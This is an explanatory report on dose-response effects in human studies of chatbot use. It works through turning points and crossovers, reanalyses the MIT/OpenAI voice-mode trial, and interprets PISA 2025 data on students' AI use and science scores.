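# Sign-reversing dose-response effects in human studies of chatbot use

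## What it means for an effect to change sign with use

A sign-reversing dose-response effect is one that helps at some levels of exposure and harms at others. The idea comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where researchers plot an outcome against the dose of a drug or poison. It also applies to the effects of chatbots, such as ChatGPT and the companion platform Character.AI, on loneliness, emotional dependence, well-being and learning. If ten minutes of use a day eases loneliness and two hours a day deepens it, no single number describes the effect, and a study that reports only an average may show something close to zero. The effect can also go from harm to benefit. A tutoring program might frustrate pupils for a week but help them learn after a month.

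*Dose* means how much of something a person receives, and in studies of chatbots it can refer to several quantities. *Amount of use* is minutes, messages or sessions per day or week. *Length of use* is how many days, months or years a person has been using a chatbot. *Feature strength* is how strongly the chatbot shows a behaviour, such as warmth, regardless of how long the person spends with it. For example, someone who has talked to a brusque assistant for three minutes a day for two years has a small amount of use, a long length of use and a low feature strength for warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied two of these quantities separately. They adjusted a language model to five strengths of "relationship-seeking" (friendliness, simulated emotion, talk about itself), and they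 compared people who spoke with it every weekday for four weeks with people who spoke with it once. In their title, "dose" means feature strength and "exposure" means repeated use, but other papers use "dose" for minutes.

A *dose-response curve* shows the outcome that the same people would have at each dose. A graph of loneliness in heavy and light users looks like a dose-response curve, but it compares different people, who may have differed before they started using the app. This problem arises with *self-chosen use*, where participants decide how much they use the chatbot. With *assigned use*, researchers set the amount at random, so the groups at each dose start out alike on average. Many trials assign the chatbot but let participants choose how many minutes they use it. Such a trial can estimate the *average treatment effect* well, which is the mean difference in outcome between people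 assigned to one condition and people assigned to another. But the minutes are a *post-treatment variable*, which means that researchers measure them after assignment and that the assignment may have changed them. Grouping participants by their minutes therefore brings back the problem of self-chosen use, even in a randomised study.

Researchers often state effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. A gain of 0.20 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

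### Turning point, break-even point and crossover

Suppose that a chatbot changes well-being, compared with no use at all, by

effect = 0.04d − 0.002d² SD

at d minutes a day. The numbers are invented. The first term is a benefit that accrues at a steady rate, and the second is a cost that grows with the square of the time, so that it hardly matters early on. At two minutes the benefit is 0.08 SD and the cost 0.008. At twenty minutes each is 0.80 and they cancel.

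| Minutes a day | Effect compared with no use (SD) | Effect of slightly more use (SD per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 5 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 15 | +0.15 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 25 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

The *turning point* is the dose at which the effect of additional exposure changes sign. The slope of this curve is 0.04 − 0.004d, which reaches zero at 10 minutes. The *break-even point* is the dose at which the total effect, compared with no exposure, changes sign, which here is 20 minutes. Someone who uses the chatbot for 15 minutes a day is 0.15 SD better off than with no use, so stopping would leave them worse off, but they would gain a further 0.05 SD by cutting back to 10. A news report that the chatbot "becomes harmful after ten minutes" would confuse the turning point with the break-even point.

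In this formula, the break-even point is twice the turning point because the curve is a parabola that starts at zero. Real curves may not follow this rule. A curve can also turn without ever reaching a break-even point, for example if the benefit falls from 0.20 to 0.10 SD and stays there. A turning point is therefore not enough to show net harm, and researchers can establish a break-even point only if they know what would have happened at a dose of zero.

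A *crossover* is the dose at which the better of two chatbot versions becomes the worse one. If a plainer version of the same product has an effect of 0.01d, the original does more good below 15 minutes a day and the plainer one does more good above 15. At the crossover, both versions leave the user 0.15 SD better off than no chatbot would, so "worse" here means only less helpful. With other numbers, the crossover could fall at a dose where both versions do harm. The best-known reversal in chatbot research is at most a crossover, because the trial behind it had no group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial, which compared ChatGPT's voice and text modes over four weeks.

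### How an average hides a reversal, and what else looks like one

If 70% of users gain 0.10 SD and 30% lose 0.20 SD, the mean effect is 0.07 − 0.06 = +0.01 SD. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that the product has almost no effect, even though it makes 30% of users noticeably worse off.

Something similar happens when everyone has the same curve and people differ only in how much they use the product. Take the worked curve and a population whose use averages 10 minutes a day. If every person uses exactly 10 minutes, the mean effect is +0.20 SD. If half use nothing and half use 20 minutes, the mean dose is still 10 but the mean effect is zero. In general, with mean use m and a standard deviation of use s, the mean effect is 0.04m − 0.002(m² + s²), so spread in use lowers the average by 0.002s². Average minutes per user, which any company can get from its servers, is therefore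 a poor guide to average benefit. The most emotional use does seem to be concentrated among a few users. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, drew on an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. Even among heavy users of the voice mode, only a small group had emotionally expressive exchanges in a large share of their conversations. According to the report, effects on such a group may disappear in platform-wide averages.

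The 70/30 example doesn't specify who the 30% are. They may be the heavy users, in which case the curve reverses and cutting down would help them. Or they may be people who respond badly at any dose, so that nobody's curve reverses and a time limit would reduce the harm without producing a benefit. These two cases are hard to tell apart, as data on social media show. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, analysed answers from about 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Non-users and the heaviest users, especially among boys, were more likely than light users to report very low life satisfaction and also more likely to report the maximum. For boys in Central and Eastern Europe, the correlation between use and satisfaction was −.01, yet the heaviest users were 59% more likely than light users to report low satisfaction. Twenge and colleagues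 attribute the near-zero correlation to a curved relation. The difference in spread seems to explain more of this pattern, since mean satisfaction differed only slightly between the two groups (7.81 and 7.70 out of 10) while the standard deviation was 2.25 in one and 2.79 in the other.

*Diminishing returns* are a milder pattern, in which each additional minute of use adds less than the one before but still adds something, so the curve flattens without turning. When the data include few heavy users, it is difficult to tell a flat stretch from the start of a decline. Fitting a parabola does not help distinguish them, because every parabola turns somewhere.

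Benefits can also fade with repetition. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated how engaging the model was after each conversation, on a 100-point scale. The relationship-seeking versions led the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points in the first session and by 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose, each by somewhat under 0.2 points a session. If those trends had continued, the ratings would have crossed about eleven sessions later, but the trial did not run that long and the trends might not have held. The advantage therefore shrank with use but did not reverse within the trial. Ratings did change direction with the strength of the trait, as moderately relationship-seeking models scored highest and the most intense version scored lower.

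### Why use might help at first and harm later

A reversal requires at least one helpful process and one harmful process that grow at different rates. If a chatbot only did harm, outcomes would worsen from the first minute of use. Researchers' explanations mostly concern the harmful process, and all of them are still hypotheses about what causes reversals.

An effect might change sign with use because chatbots take time from other people. The first minutes with a companion chatbot might replace idle scrolling and later ones an evening with friends, so the harm per minute would rise. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them (37%) again about 12 months later. People who were more engaged with the chatbot at follow-up spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17), and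 people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The estimated indirect effect of engagement on well-being through in-person time was small, at about −0.02. The survey measured in-person time only at follow-up, so a shrinking social life may have led to the chatbot use rather than the reverse. The most intensive users at the outset were also less likely to return. The result is consistent with chatbot use displacing time with others, but because Zhang and colleagues fitted straight lines, it doesn't show whether the harm per minute rises with use, as a reversal would require.

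For learning and skill, the usual suspected cause is that people practise less when they delegate work to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants with an AI assistant did better while they had it, but after it was removed they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This is strong evidence of harm, but the effect changes sign between performance with help and performance without it, rather than between two doses. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) comes closer to varying the dose. The researchers varied the price of AI help on logic puzzles, and participants asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked for help performed worse afterwards, but they chose whether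 to ask, and people who were already struggling may have asked more. To address this, the researchers modelled each person's initial ability separately from later change, and found that skill improved more among those who had put in more independent effort.

A formal model shows how such a loss could produce a true break-even point in length of use. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) compares a learner who can delegate to AI with the same learner, at the same initial skill, who cannot. Without AI, performance loss at time t is (1 − θ)², where θ is skill at that time. The performance gap is the loss with delegation minus the loss without it, so a negative gap means that delegation is ahead. The gap can be negative early on because the AI covers for missing skill, but the learner also practises less. The model defines a final crossing time, after which the gap stays positive.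 This report calls that a break-even point because the comparison is with no AI. After it, the delegating learner's skill may settle at a low level, which makes the deficit permanent, or both learners may become highly skilled, in which case the deficit shrinks towards zero. Learners who begin above a certain skill get no early advantage, so the effect does not reverse for them. The reversal follows mathematically from the model's assumptions, but when it would occur for actual students is an empirical question.

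Novelty may also wear off. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), participants did therapy exercises for two weeks with a language model that spoke through either a robot or a chatbot. Engagement fell with the chatbot and rose with the robot. The pattern is not universal. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), users of a companion agent wrote less over two weeks but rated it slightly more helpful in the second week (mean 5.14) than in the first (4.94). Fading novelty alone can only reduce a benefit to zero. For the effect to become negative, some harm must remain after the novelty fades. Attachment is one possible harm, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues reported more sadness at the end of conversations as the month went on, by about 2 points a week. Most of that rise came in the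 final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

### The Goldilocks hypothesis

In research on digital media the idea of a best middle dose goes back to Przybylski and Weinstein (2017), in *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*. They set it against the displacement hypothesis, on which each additional hour of screen time does further harm because it crowds out something better. Their "digital Goldilocks hypothesis" held that moderate use is harmless and may help, because a teenager with too little of it misses out on information and friends. They had questionnaires from 120,115 English 15-year-olds about four activities, on weekdays and at weekends, and fitted a parabola to each. Well-being peaked at 1 hour 40 minutes of weekday gaming, for instance, and at 1 hour 57 minutes of weekday smartphone use. (The paper calls these "inflection points"; they are turning points in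 the sense used here.)

The data supported the hypothesized decline more consistently than the hypothesized rise. Above the peak, well-being declined with more use in all eight cases, though the decline accounted for 1% or less of the differences in well-being between adolescents. Below the peak, well-being rose with use in three cases, was flat in four, and fell in one, weekend smartphone use. Most of the curves are therefore closer to "no difference up to a point" than to "some is better than none". The adolescents chose how much to use the technology, and Przybylski and Weinstein noted that teenagers who give extreme answers for fun might have exaggerated the links.

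Later studies, which also observed self-chosen use, have given the hypothesis mixed support. Przybylski, Orben and Weinstein (2020), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, repeated the test on caregivers' reports about 35,718 American children and found peaks at 1 hour 3 minutes of television and 1 hour 19 minutes of other devices, this time with small slopes on both sides. They estimated that a child would need more than four and a half hours a day of either before a caregiver could notice the difference. In Australia, a study of 100,991 students by Ben Singh and colleagues again found that moderate users of social media did best. HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026) reports that the odds of low well-being in grades 7 to 9 were about three times as high for the heaviest-using girls as for moderate users, and a little over twice as high for boys.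 The best dose varied with age and sex, however. Scimex's *Is social media bad for teen mental health?* reports that girls in years 4 to 6 did best with no social media, while for boys in years 10 to 12 non-use carried more risk than heavy use.

How researchers measure screen time also seems to affect whether they find that wellbeing peaks at moderate use. In *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing*, Chang (2025) used diaries in which British 14-year-olds recorded whole days, and found little support for such a peak. Happiness fell steadily with more social screen time and browsing, and hardly varied with gaming or video. Chang observes that studies based on adolescents' own estimates of their screen time have supported the hypothesis of a peak, while diary studies have not, so part of the curve may come from how people estimate their hours.

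Studies that follow the same adolescents from year to year come closer to measuring a dose-response curve, and they have found small effects. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) found the inverted U when comparing different people aged 16 to 21, but not at ages 10 to 15. Within individuals, heavier use than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later only at certain ages, such as 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne and estimated that more than two hours of use a day, compared with less than one, led to about 6 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people a year later. Neither study tested whether an individual adolescent has a best dose, because the first study's year-to-year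 model was linear and the second compared two levels of use, and neither method can reveal a peak.

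## Judging the claim that voice chatbots help briefly and harm with long use

In chatbot research, the finding that comes closest to showing that a moderate dose is best concerns ChatGPT's voice mode. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that voice modes were associated with "better well-being when used briefly, but worse outcomes ...". The evidence came from a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, so the claim seemed better supported than those based on surveys of teenagers' screen use. Fang and colleagues, who reported the trial, have since dropped the finding from their abstract. It still merits examination because the same problems can arise in any trial that assigns a chatbot at random and lets participants decide how long to use it.

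### The trial

Fang and colleagues analysed data from 981 American adults with a mean age of about 40. Roughly half already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and about 70% had never used its voice mode. The researchers asked participants to talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The button to the next page of the daily survey appeared only after five minutes.

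The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which crossed three modalities with three types of conversation. Participants typed to ordinary ChatGPT, spoke with a neutral-voice version, or spoke with an engaging-voice version. The researchers instructed the neutral voice to be formal and keep an even tone whatever the user was feeling, and the engaging voice to be more responsive and expressive. Within each modality, one group picked their own topics (the open-ended condition), another received a new personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and a third received a new non-personal prompt each day, such as how historical events shaped technology.

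Neutral voice therefore differed from text in two ways: participants heard it instead of reading it, and it was colder than ordinary ChatGPT. Either difference could explain any gap in outcomes between its users and text users.

The trial had four outcomes, all from questionnaires:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- socialising with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, which covers distress at being without it and a sense of needing it
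- problematic use, from 1 to 5, which covers excessive and compulsive use

Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the researchers had asked for. Individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, with most people near the bottom of that range. Fang and colleagues do not report the standard deviation, but the confidence intervals around the differences between modalities imply that it was about 2.7 minutes, so someone one SD above the average used the chatbot for about eight minutes a day. "Prolonged" use in this trial therefore mostly means eight or ten minutes a day instead of five, and the trial contains almost no information about people who talk to a chatbot for an hour or more. The word also refers to daily use, not the number of weeks, and Fang and colleagues did not test whether voice helped in the first week and harmed in the fourth.

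Every participant in Fang and colleagues' study had a chatbot, so there was no unexposed group to rule out other causes of change. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did socialising, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both trends. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a control group that played word games for 21 days, and they found no significant effect of a companion chatbot on loneliness.

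### What the March 2025 paper reported

The central analysis was a regression that predicted each participant's week 4 score from modality, conversation type, the starting value of the outcome, age, gender and average daily minutes. Because the model included minutes, the coefficient for a voice mode estimates how its users differed from text users *who spent the same amount of time*.

On that comparison, both voices had better outcomes than text. People with the neutral voice scored 0.040 points lower on loneliness, 0.074 lower on dependence and 0.029 lower on problematic use. For the engaging voice, the differences were 0.034, 0.114 and 0.041. Socialising hardly differed. All of these differences are small, at about 0.05 SD for loneliness and about 0.16 SD for the largest, which was on dependence.

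Heavier users did worse on every outcome. Each additional standard deviation in minutes of use was associated with 0.034 points more loneliness, 0.054 less socialising, 0.106 more dependence and 0.040 more problematic use. Participants assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.032 points) but less dependent (by 0.058 points) than those with open-ended conversations.

The claim about brief and prolonged use comes from a further regression, which included terms called *interactions* that let the slope for minutes differ between modalities. For the neutral voice, the interaction was −0.055 for socialising (p = 0.003) and +0.028 for problematic use (p = 0.002). Each additional SD of minutes was therefore associated with 0.035 points less socialising among text users and 0.090 points less among neutral-voice users. The other six interactions between modality and minutes were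 not significant.

The summaries of the trial claimed more than this. In the March abstract, Fang and colleagues wrote that voice's advantages on loneliness and dependence diminished at high levels of use, but the interactions for those two outcomes were not significant. The interactions for problematic use and socialising were significant, though on socialising the neutral voice had no advantage over text at average use. OpenAI attributed the pattern to "voice modes" in general, although the engaging voice had no significant interaction on any outcome. OpenAI also said that the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the other modalities. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang et al., 2025) repeated the result for the neutral voice alongside an analysis of OpenAI's platform data.

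### Whether there is a crossover

The appendix to the March paper contains enough to calculate where a crossover between voice and text would fall. For socialising, the fitted difference between neutral voice and text is

difference = 0.008 − 0.055z

where z is the number of SDs by which someone's daily minutes exceed the average. The difference is zero at z = 0.15, or about 5.7 minutes a day. The table gives the same calculation for all outcomes, with the SD of 2.7 minutes estimated above.

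| Modality and outcome | Difference from text at average use | Change per SD of minutes | Lines cross at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice: loneliness | −0.039 | +0.011 | about 15 min |
| Neutral voice: socialising | +0.008 | −0.055 (significant) | about 5.7 min |
| Neutral voice: dependence | −0.072 | +0.026 | about 13 min |
| Neutral voice: problematic use | −0.027 | +0.028 (significant) | about 7.9 min |
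| Engaging voice: loneliness | −0.032 | +0.002 | beyond the observed range |
| Engaging voice: socialising | +0.023 | −0.014 | about 10 min |
| Engaging voice: dependence | −0.111 | +0.005 | beyond the observed range |
| Engaging voice: problematic use | −0.037 | +0.002 | beyond the observed range |

For the neutral voice, the estimated crossovers fall within the range of use that the researchers observed, and two of them fall at levels of use that many participants had. But any two straight lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel, so a crossing point is not evidence of a reversal. The data would have to rule out parallel lines, and for most rows of the table they do not, even using the figures as Fang and colleagues published them. The predicted harm is also slight. At about 10.7 minutes a day, two SDs above average, neutral-voice users would score 0.10 points below text users on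 the socialising scale, or about 0.11 SD.

In all three modalities, the fitted lines have no turning point, and predicted outcomes worsen from the first minute onwards. So "better when used briefly" could only mean that a few minutes of voice was associated with better scores than a few minutes of text.

### The revised result

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, describe the same trial of 981 people but report a different result. They now write that they detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions, but that participants who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. They have dropped the interaction between voice and minutes from the abstract, along with the effects of personal and non-personal topics, and give no reason there for the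 change.

The earlier claim still appeared in OpenAI's summary in June 2026 and in MIT Media Lab's copy of that text, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, in August 2026. Full copies of the March paper are also easy to find. Anyone who sees the claim cited to this trial should check which version is cited; the later one has "Extended" in its title.

The March paper already contained an analysis that agrees with the revision. Besides the regressions on week-4 scores, Fang and colleagues fitted a model to all the weekly questionnaires, accounting for repeated answers from the same person. In that model, neither voice differed significantly from text on any of the four outcomes, while minutes of use predicted all four.

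A check of the regression tables suggests why the two analyses disagreed. Every regression has an F statistic, which tests all its predictors together. It depends on the share of variance that the model explains (R²), the number of predictors (k) and the residual degrees of freedom (df), which are roughly the number of observations minus the number of predictors:

F = (R² / k) ÷ ((1 − R²) / df)

The loneliness regression with modality interactions has ten predictors, an R² of 0.749 and an F of 1,460.6. These values imply about 4,900 residual degrees of freedom, but the table lists only 981 observations. The weekly data set had 4,905 rows, five for each of the 981 participants. Most likely, the researchers ran the week-4 regressions on the weekly file and counted each person's final score five times. Duplicating the data this way leaves the coefficients unchanged but makes the standard errors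 too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

This explanation is an inference from the published figures, and Fang and colleagues do not mention it in the revised abstract, but it fits the revision well. With standard errors 2.2 times as large, the p-values of the two neutral-voice interactions rise from 0.003 and 0.002 to a little under 0.2. The associations between minutes of use and worse outcomes remain significant, and the weakest, for loneliness, has a p-value of about 0.01.

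### Why holding minutes constant breaks the randomised comparison

Even with correct standard errors, the March analysis would not have shown how voice affects people. The researchers randomised modality, but participants chose how many minutes to spend, and modality influenced that choice. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Minutes are therefore a post-treatment variable, and comparing voice and text users who spent equal time means comparing different kinds of people.

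For example, suppose half the participants are sociable and end the month with a loneliness score of 2.0, and the other half are solitary and end it with 2.4. Neither the modality nor the time spent affects these scores. Solitary people talk to the chatbot two minutes longer than sociable people, and everyone talks two minutes longer when the chatbot has a voice.

| | Sociable people | Solitary people | Average loneliness |
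|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 min, loneliness 2.0 | 6 min, loneliness 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Voice | 6 min, loneliness 2.0 | 8 min, loneliness 2.4 | 2.2 |

The randomised comparison correctly shows that voice makes no difference (2.2 in both rows). But among people who used the chatbot for six minutes, the text users are all solitary and the voice users are all sociable, so voice appears to reduce loneliness by 0.4 points. A regression that includes minutes fits these four cells perfectly, with coefficients of −0.4 for voice and +0.2 per minute, but neither reflects a real effect. In the March paper, too, voice looked beneficial at equal minutes and more minutes looked harmful.

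We can estimate the size of this problem in the actual trial. In a linear regression, the unadjusted difference between two groups equals the difference adjusted for minutes plus the coefficient for minutes times the groups' difference in minutes. The formula is only approximate here because the model includes other variables, but randomisation should have balanced those. Compared with text, the neutral voice raised use by about 0.45 SD and the engaging voice by about 0.67 SD. For the engaging voice, the estimated unadjusted difference in dependence is therefore −0.114 + 0.106 × 0.67 = −0.043.

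| Outcome | Neutral voice, equal minutes | Neutral voice, no adjustment | Engaging voice, equal minutes | Engaging voice, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.040 | −0.025 | −0.034 | −0.011 |
| Socialising | +0.012 | −0.012 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| Dependence | −0.074 | −0.026 | −0.114 | −0.043 |
| Problematic use | −0.029 | −0.011 | −0.041 | −0.014 |

On the three outcomes where voice had looked better, about 40% to 70% of the advantage came from the adjustment. The remaining advantage on each outcome is smaller than its standard error when that error is 2.2 times the published one. The adjustment matters most for the engaging voice's difference in dependence, which at equal minutes would have stayed significant even with the larger standard error (p of about 0.01). Correcting the standard errors alone therefore does not remove every effect of modality.

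Adjusting for minutes of use can show whether a minute of voice is better for someone than a minute of text, but only if nothing outside the model influences both minutes and outcomes. Fang and colleagues did control for loneliness at the start, which helps. But someone who went through a separation in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, and no variable in the model would capture that. The adjustment is also a poor guide for a company deciding whether to offer a voice mode. If additional minutes harm people and voice leads them to spend more minutes, that harm is part of the effect of voice, and holding minutes constant leaves it out.

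Two less visible choices cause the same problem. The researchers measured "initial" dependence and problematic use after participants had already spent a week with their assigned chatbot, so controlling for those values removes any effect that had appeared by then. They also analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and based some of the exclusions on how participants had used the chatbot. If people who disliked the formal, neutral voice tended to drop out or use it too little to be included, the remaining neutral-voice users were no longer comparable with the remaining text users, even before anyone adjusted for minutes of use.

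### Problems with the interaction

The interaction compares the slope for minutes of use in one modality with the slope in another, and both slopes are affected by participants choosing how long to use the chatbot. Someone who talks for fifteen minutes a day to a voice that stays formal whatever they tell it may already be more isolated than someone who types to ordinary ChatGPT for the same time. Socialising would then fall more steeply with minutes in the neutral-voice group, even if the voice harmed nobody.

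The researchers also measured minutes differently for text, using heuristics to estimate how long people spent typing. Random error in a predictor usually flattens its slope, which would make the text line look flatter than the voice lines. This error cannot be the whole explanation, since the engaging voice should then have shown the same steepening as the neutral voice, and it hardly did. But it is a reason to be cautious about small differences in slope between text and speech.

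A straight-line interaction also cannot show the shape of a dose-response curve. In the model, going from two minutes to five has the same effect as going from twelve to fifteen. If neutral voice and text were equivalent up to ten minutes and diverged only after that, the fitted lines would still tilt over the whole range, falsely suggesting that voice was better at low use. Since use was heavily skewed, a few people with long daily conversations could have strongly influenced the tilt. To establish a crossover, researchers would need to show that voice is better among light users and, separately, that it is worse among heavy ones.

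Fang and colleagues tested whether minutes of use interacted with two voice modes and two conversation types on each of four outcomes, which makes sixteen tests. None of their pre-registered questions mentioned minutes. Four of the sixteen interactions were significant at the 5% level. If the standard errors were right, chance alone would produce about one, and the result for problematic use would pass even a strict correction for sixteen tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. Multiple testing alone would then not be a decisive objection. But if the standard errors were 2.2 times too small, each test had a 38% probability of appearing significant when there was no effect, and chance alone would produce about six significant results.

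The two significant interactions with conversation type do not suggest a consistent process either. Among participants with non-personal topics, more minutes went with a smaller loss of socialising than in open-ended conversations (+0.052 per SD), but with a larger rise in dependence (+0.051). Both could be true, for instance if people came to rely on the chatbot for information without seeing less of their friends, but both could equally be chance results.

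### Why the hypothesis is still worth testing

The researchers stated their claim more cautiously than many of the people who have repeated it. In the March paper, Fang and colleagues wrote that voice's positive effects "might diminish or become negative" with time and that the neutral voice "potentially" led to less socialising. OpenAI advised against generalising from the results, noted that meaningful changes in well-being may take longer than a month to observe, and wrote that the design could not establish whether factors such as the amount of daily use caused the outcomes.

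That last caveat applies equally to the finding that remained after the revision. Heavier users ended the month worse off, but the trial did not establish whether their use was the cause. The strongest association was with emotional dependence, where reverse causation is especially plausible because a person who has come to need a chatbot will spend more time with it.

The revised result doesn't rule out the reversal. With the larger standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the neutral voice's interaction on socialising runs from about −0.13 to +0.02. That range includes zero, but also an interaction more than twice as strong as the March estimate. Because few participants used the chatbot for more than ten minutes a day, a reversal that sets in at an hour a day would have gone unnoticed.

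Some weak evidence also supports the hypothesis. On all four outcomes, the estimated interaction for the neutral voice points towards harm with heavier use. They agree partly because the outcomes are related, so they are weaker evidence than four separate results would be. One possible explanation is that a spoken conversation may feel enough like company to replace a phone call to a friend, while a formal voice gives little of the comfort the friend would have given. Nobody has tested that explanation in this trial's data, and the engaging voice would presumably replace phone calls too.

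The March result does offer a prediction that an experiment could disprove. Researchers would assign both the modality and the daily minutes at random. If the hypothesis is right, people assigned to fifteen minutes a day with a formal voice should end up socialising less than people assigned to fifteen minutes of typing. At two or three minutes a day, the difference should disappear or reverse.

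## Reading surveys and long-term studies of light and heavy users

Few people in the four-week ChatGPT trial used the chatbot for more than ten minutes a day. Surveys reach far more heavy users, and some researchers have followed users for a year, but the participants in these studies chose for themselves how much to use chatbots.

### Science scores and AI use in PISA 2025

The largest such survey is PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run every few years by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Over 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. They reported how often they used AI chatbots for four purposes: summarising a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, drafting texts for writing assignments, and "to help me learn". They could answer never or almost never, once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, or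 every day or almost every day.

These answers measure the amount of use only roughly because they do not measure its length. A weekly user might spend five minutes or three hours. Heavy users are common, though. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

*Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the OECD's full results, compares students' science scores by frequency of use, after adjusting for socio-economic status.

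| Purpose | Highest scores | Pattern among users |
|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | Non-users and weekly users, about level | Weekly users score higher than rarer users and daily users |
| Summarising a text | Non-users | Monthly and weekly users score higher than rarer users and daily users |
| Preliminary research | Non-users | Same as for summarising |
| Drafting texts | Non-users | Monthly and weekly users have a less pronounced advantage |

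On the three specific tasks, non-users scored around 20 points higher than users on average. Schleicher (2026) equates this gap to about a year of schooling in *Insights and Interpretations*. *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, gives adjusted scores of 509 for students who never or almost never use AI for drafting and 481 for those who do so daily or almost daily. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100, so that 28-point gap is about 0.28 SD.

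The adjustment probably makes non-users look better, because students who use no AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones. Across OECD countries, advantaged students score 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged students, so family background raises frequent users' raw averages relative to those of non-users. This matters most for use "to help me learn", where weekly users are level with non-users after the adjustment and could well be ahead without it.

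### Why two peaks point to different kinds of student

In PISA, science scores fall from non-users to the rarest users, rise among moderate users and fall again among daily users. This differs from an inverted U, which has one peak, with non-users below it. If the pattern were a dose-response curve, asking a chatbot to summarise a text once or twice a year would lower a student's science score, and doing so every week would reverse part of the loss. Two summaries a year can hardly affect how much science someone knows, so the gap between non-users and the rarest users must mostly reflect who is in each group.

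A mix of students could produce the pattern even if AI had no effect on science scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that confident students score 520 and struggling students score 470.

| AI use | Share of confident students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 505 |
| Once or twice a year | 40% | 490 |
| Once or twice a week | 60% | 500 |
| Every day | 30% | 485 |

The averages have two peaks, even though using AI more or less often would not change any student's score. For the shares to look like this, the non-users would have to include many able students who prefer to do their own work, and the weekly users would have to include many able students who use AI selectively.

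The questionnaire data partly support this explanation. According to the OECD chapter, intrinsic motivation to learn is generally highest among weekly users, and similarly high among students who never use AI for tasks such as summarising or drafting. For those tasks, the same two groups also have the highest science scores. Non-users are also more willing than infrequent users to seek help when they are stuck.

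Students who use AI every day to help them learn score lower than non-users even though they are also highly motivated, so motivation does not explain everything. They report more curiosity and more help seeking than non-users or occasional users. They may be conscientious students who find science difficult and look for help everywhere, and Schleicher notes that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. Daily use may instead be holding them back. PISA tested and questioned each student only once, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

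Other PISA results suggest how large a gap such differences between students could produce. Students who believe that intelligence can develop scored 28 points higher in science than those who believe it is fixed, after adjustment for socio-economic status. That gap is as large as the one between students who never draft with AI and those who do so daily. Schleicher cautions that this belief may be partly a result of earlier success, and students' AI use could likewise be partly a result of their earlier performance.

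"Non-user" also means only that a student did not use AI for the purpose being analysed. Only 14% of students in OECD countries reported using AI for none of the four purposes. Someone who never uses a chatbot to draft essays may use one every day to explain chemistry. Because the OECD analysed each purpose in a separate regression, the drafting comparison does not isolate drafting from other uses, and total AI use among its non-users was not zero.

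The gaps also change sign between countries. In Thailand and Macao, students who drafted with AI weekly or daily scored 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates. In Canada and New Zealand, regular drafters scored 29 and 36 points lower, although neither country's sample met all of PISA's standards. A single effect of drafting with AI could not by itself produce both results. Schools may use AI differently, or the students who draft with it may be stronger in some countries and weaker in others.

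PISA's data on digital devices in general look more like an ordinary inverted U. Students who used devices for learning at school for up to five hours a day scored higher than those who didn't use them and those who used them for longer. The OECD suggests that the non-users' lower scores may partly reflect schools that are short of devices. The left side of such a curve depends heavily on why people don't use the technology. Many students who avoid free chatbots probably chose to, unlike students whose schools have too few laptops.

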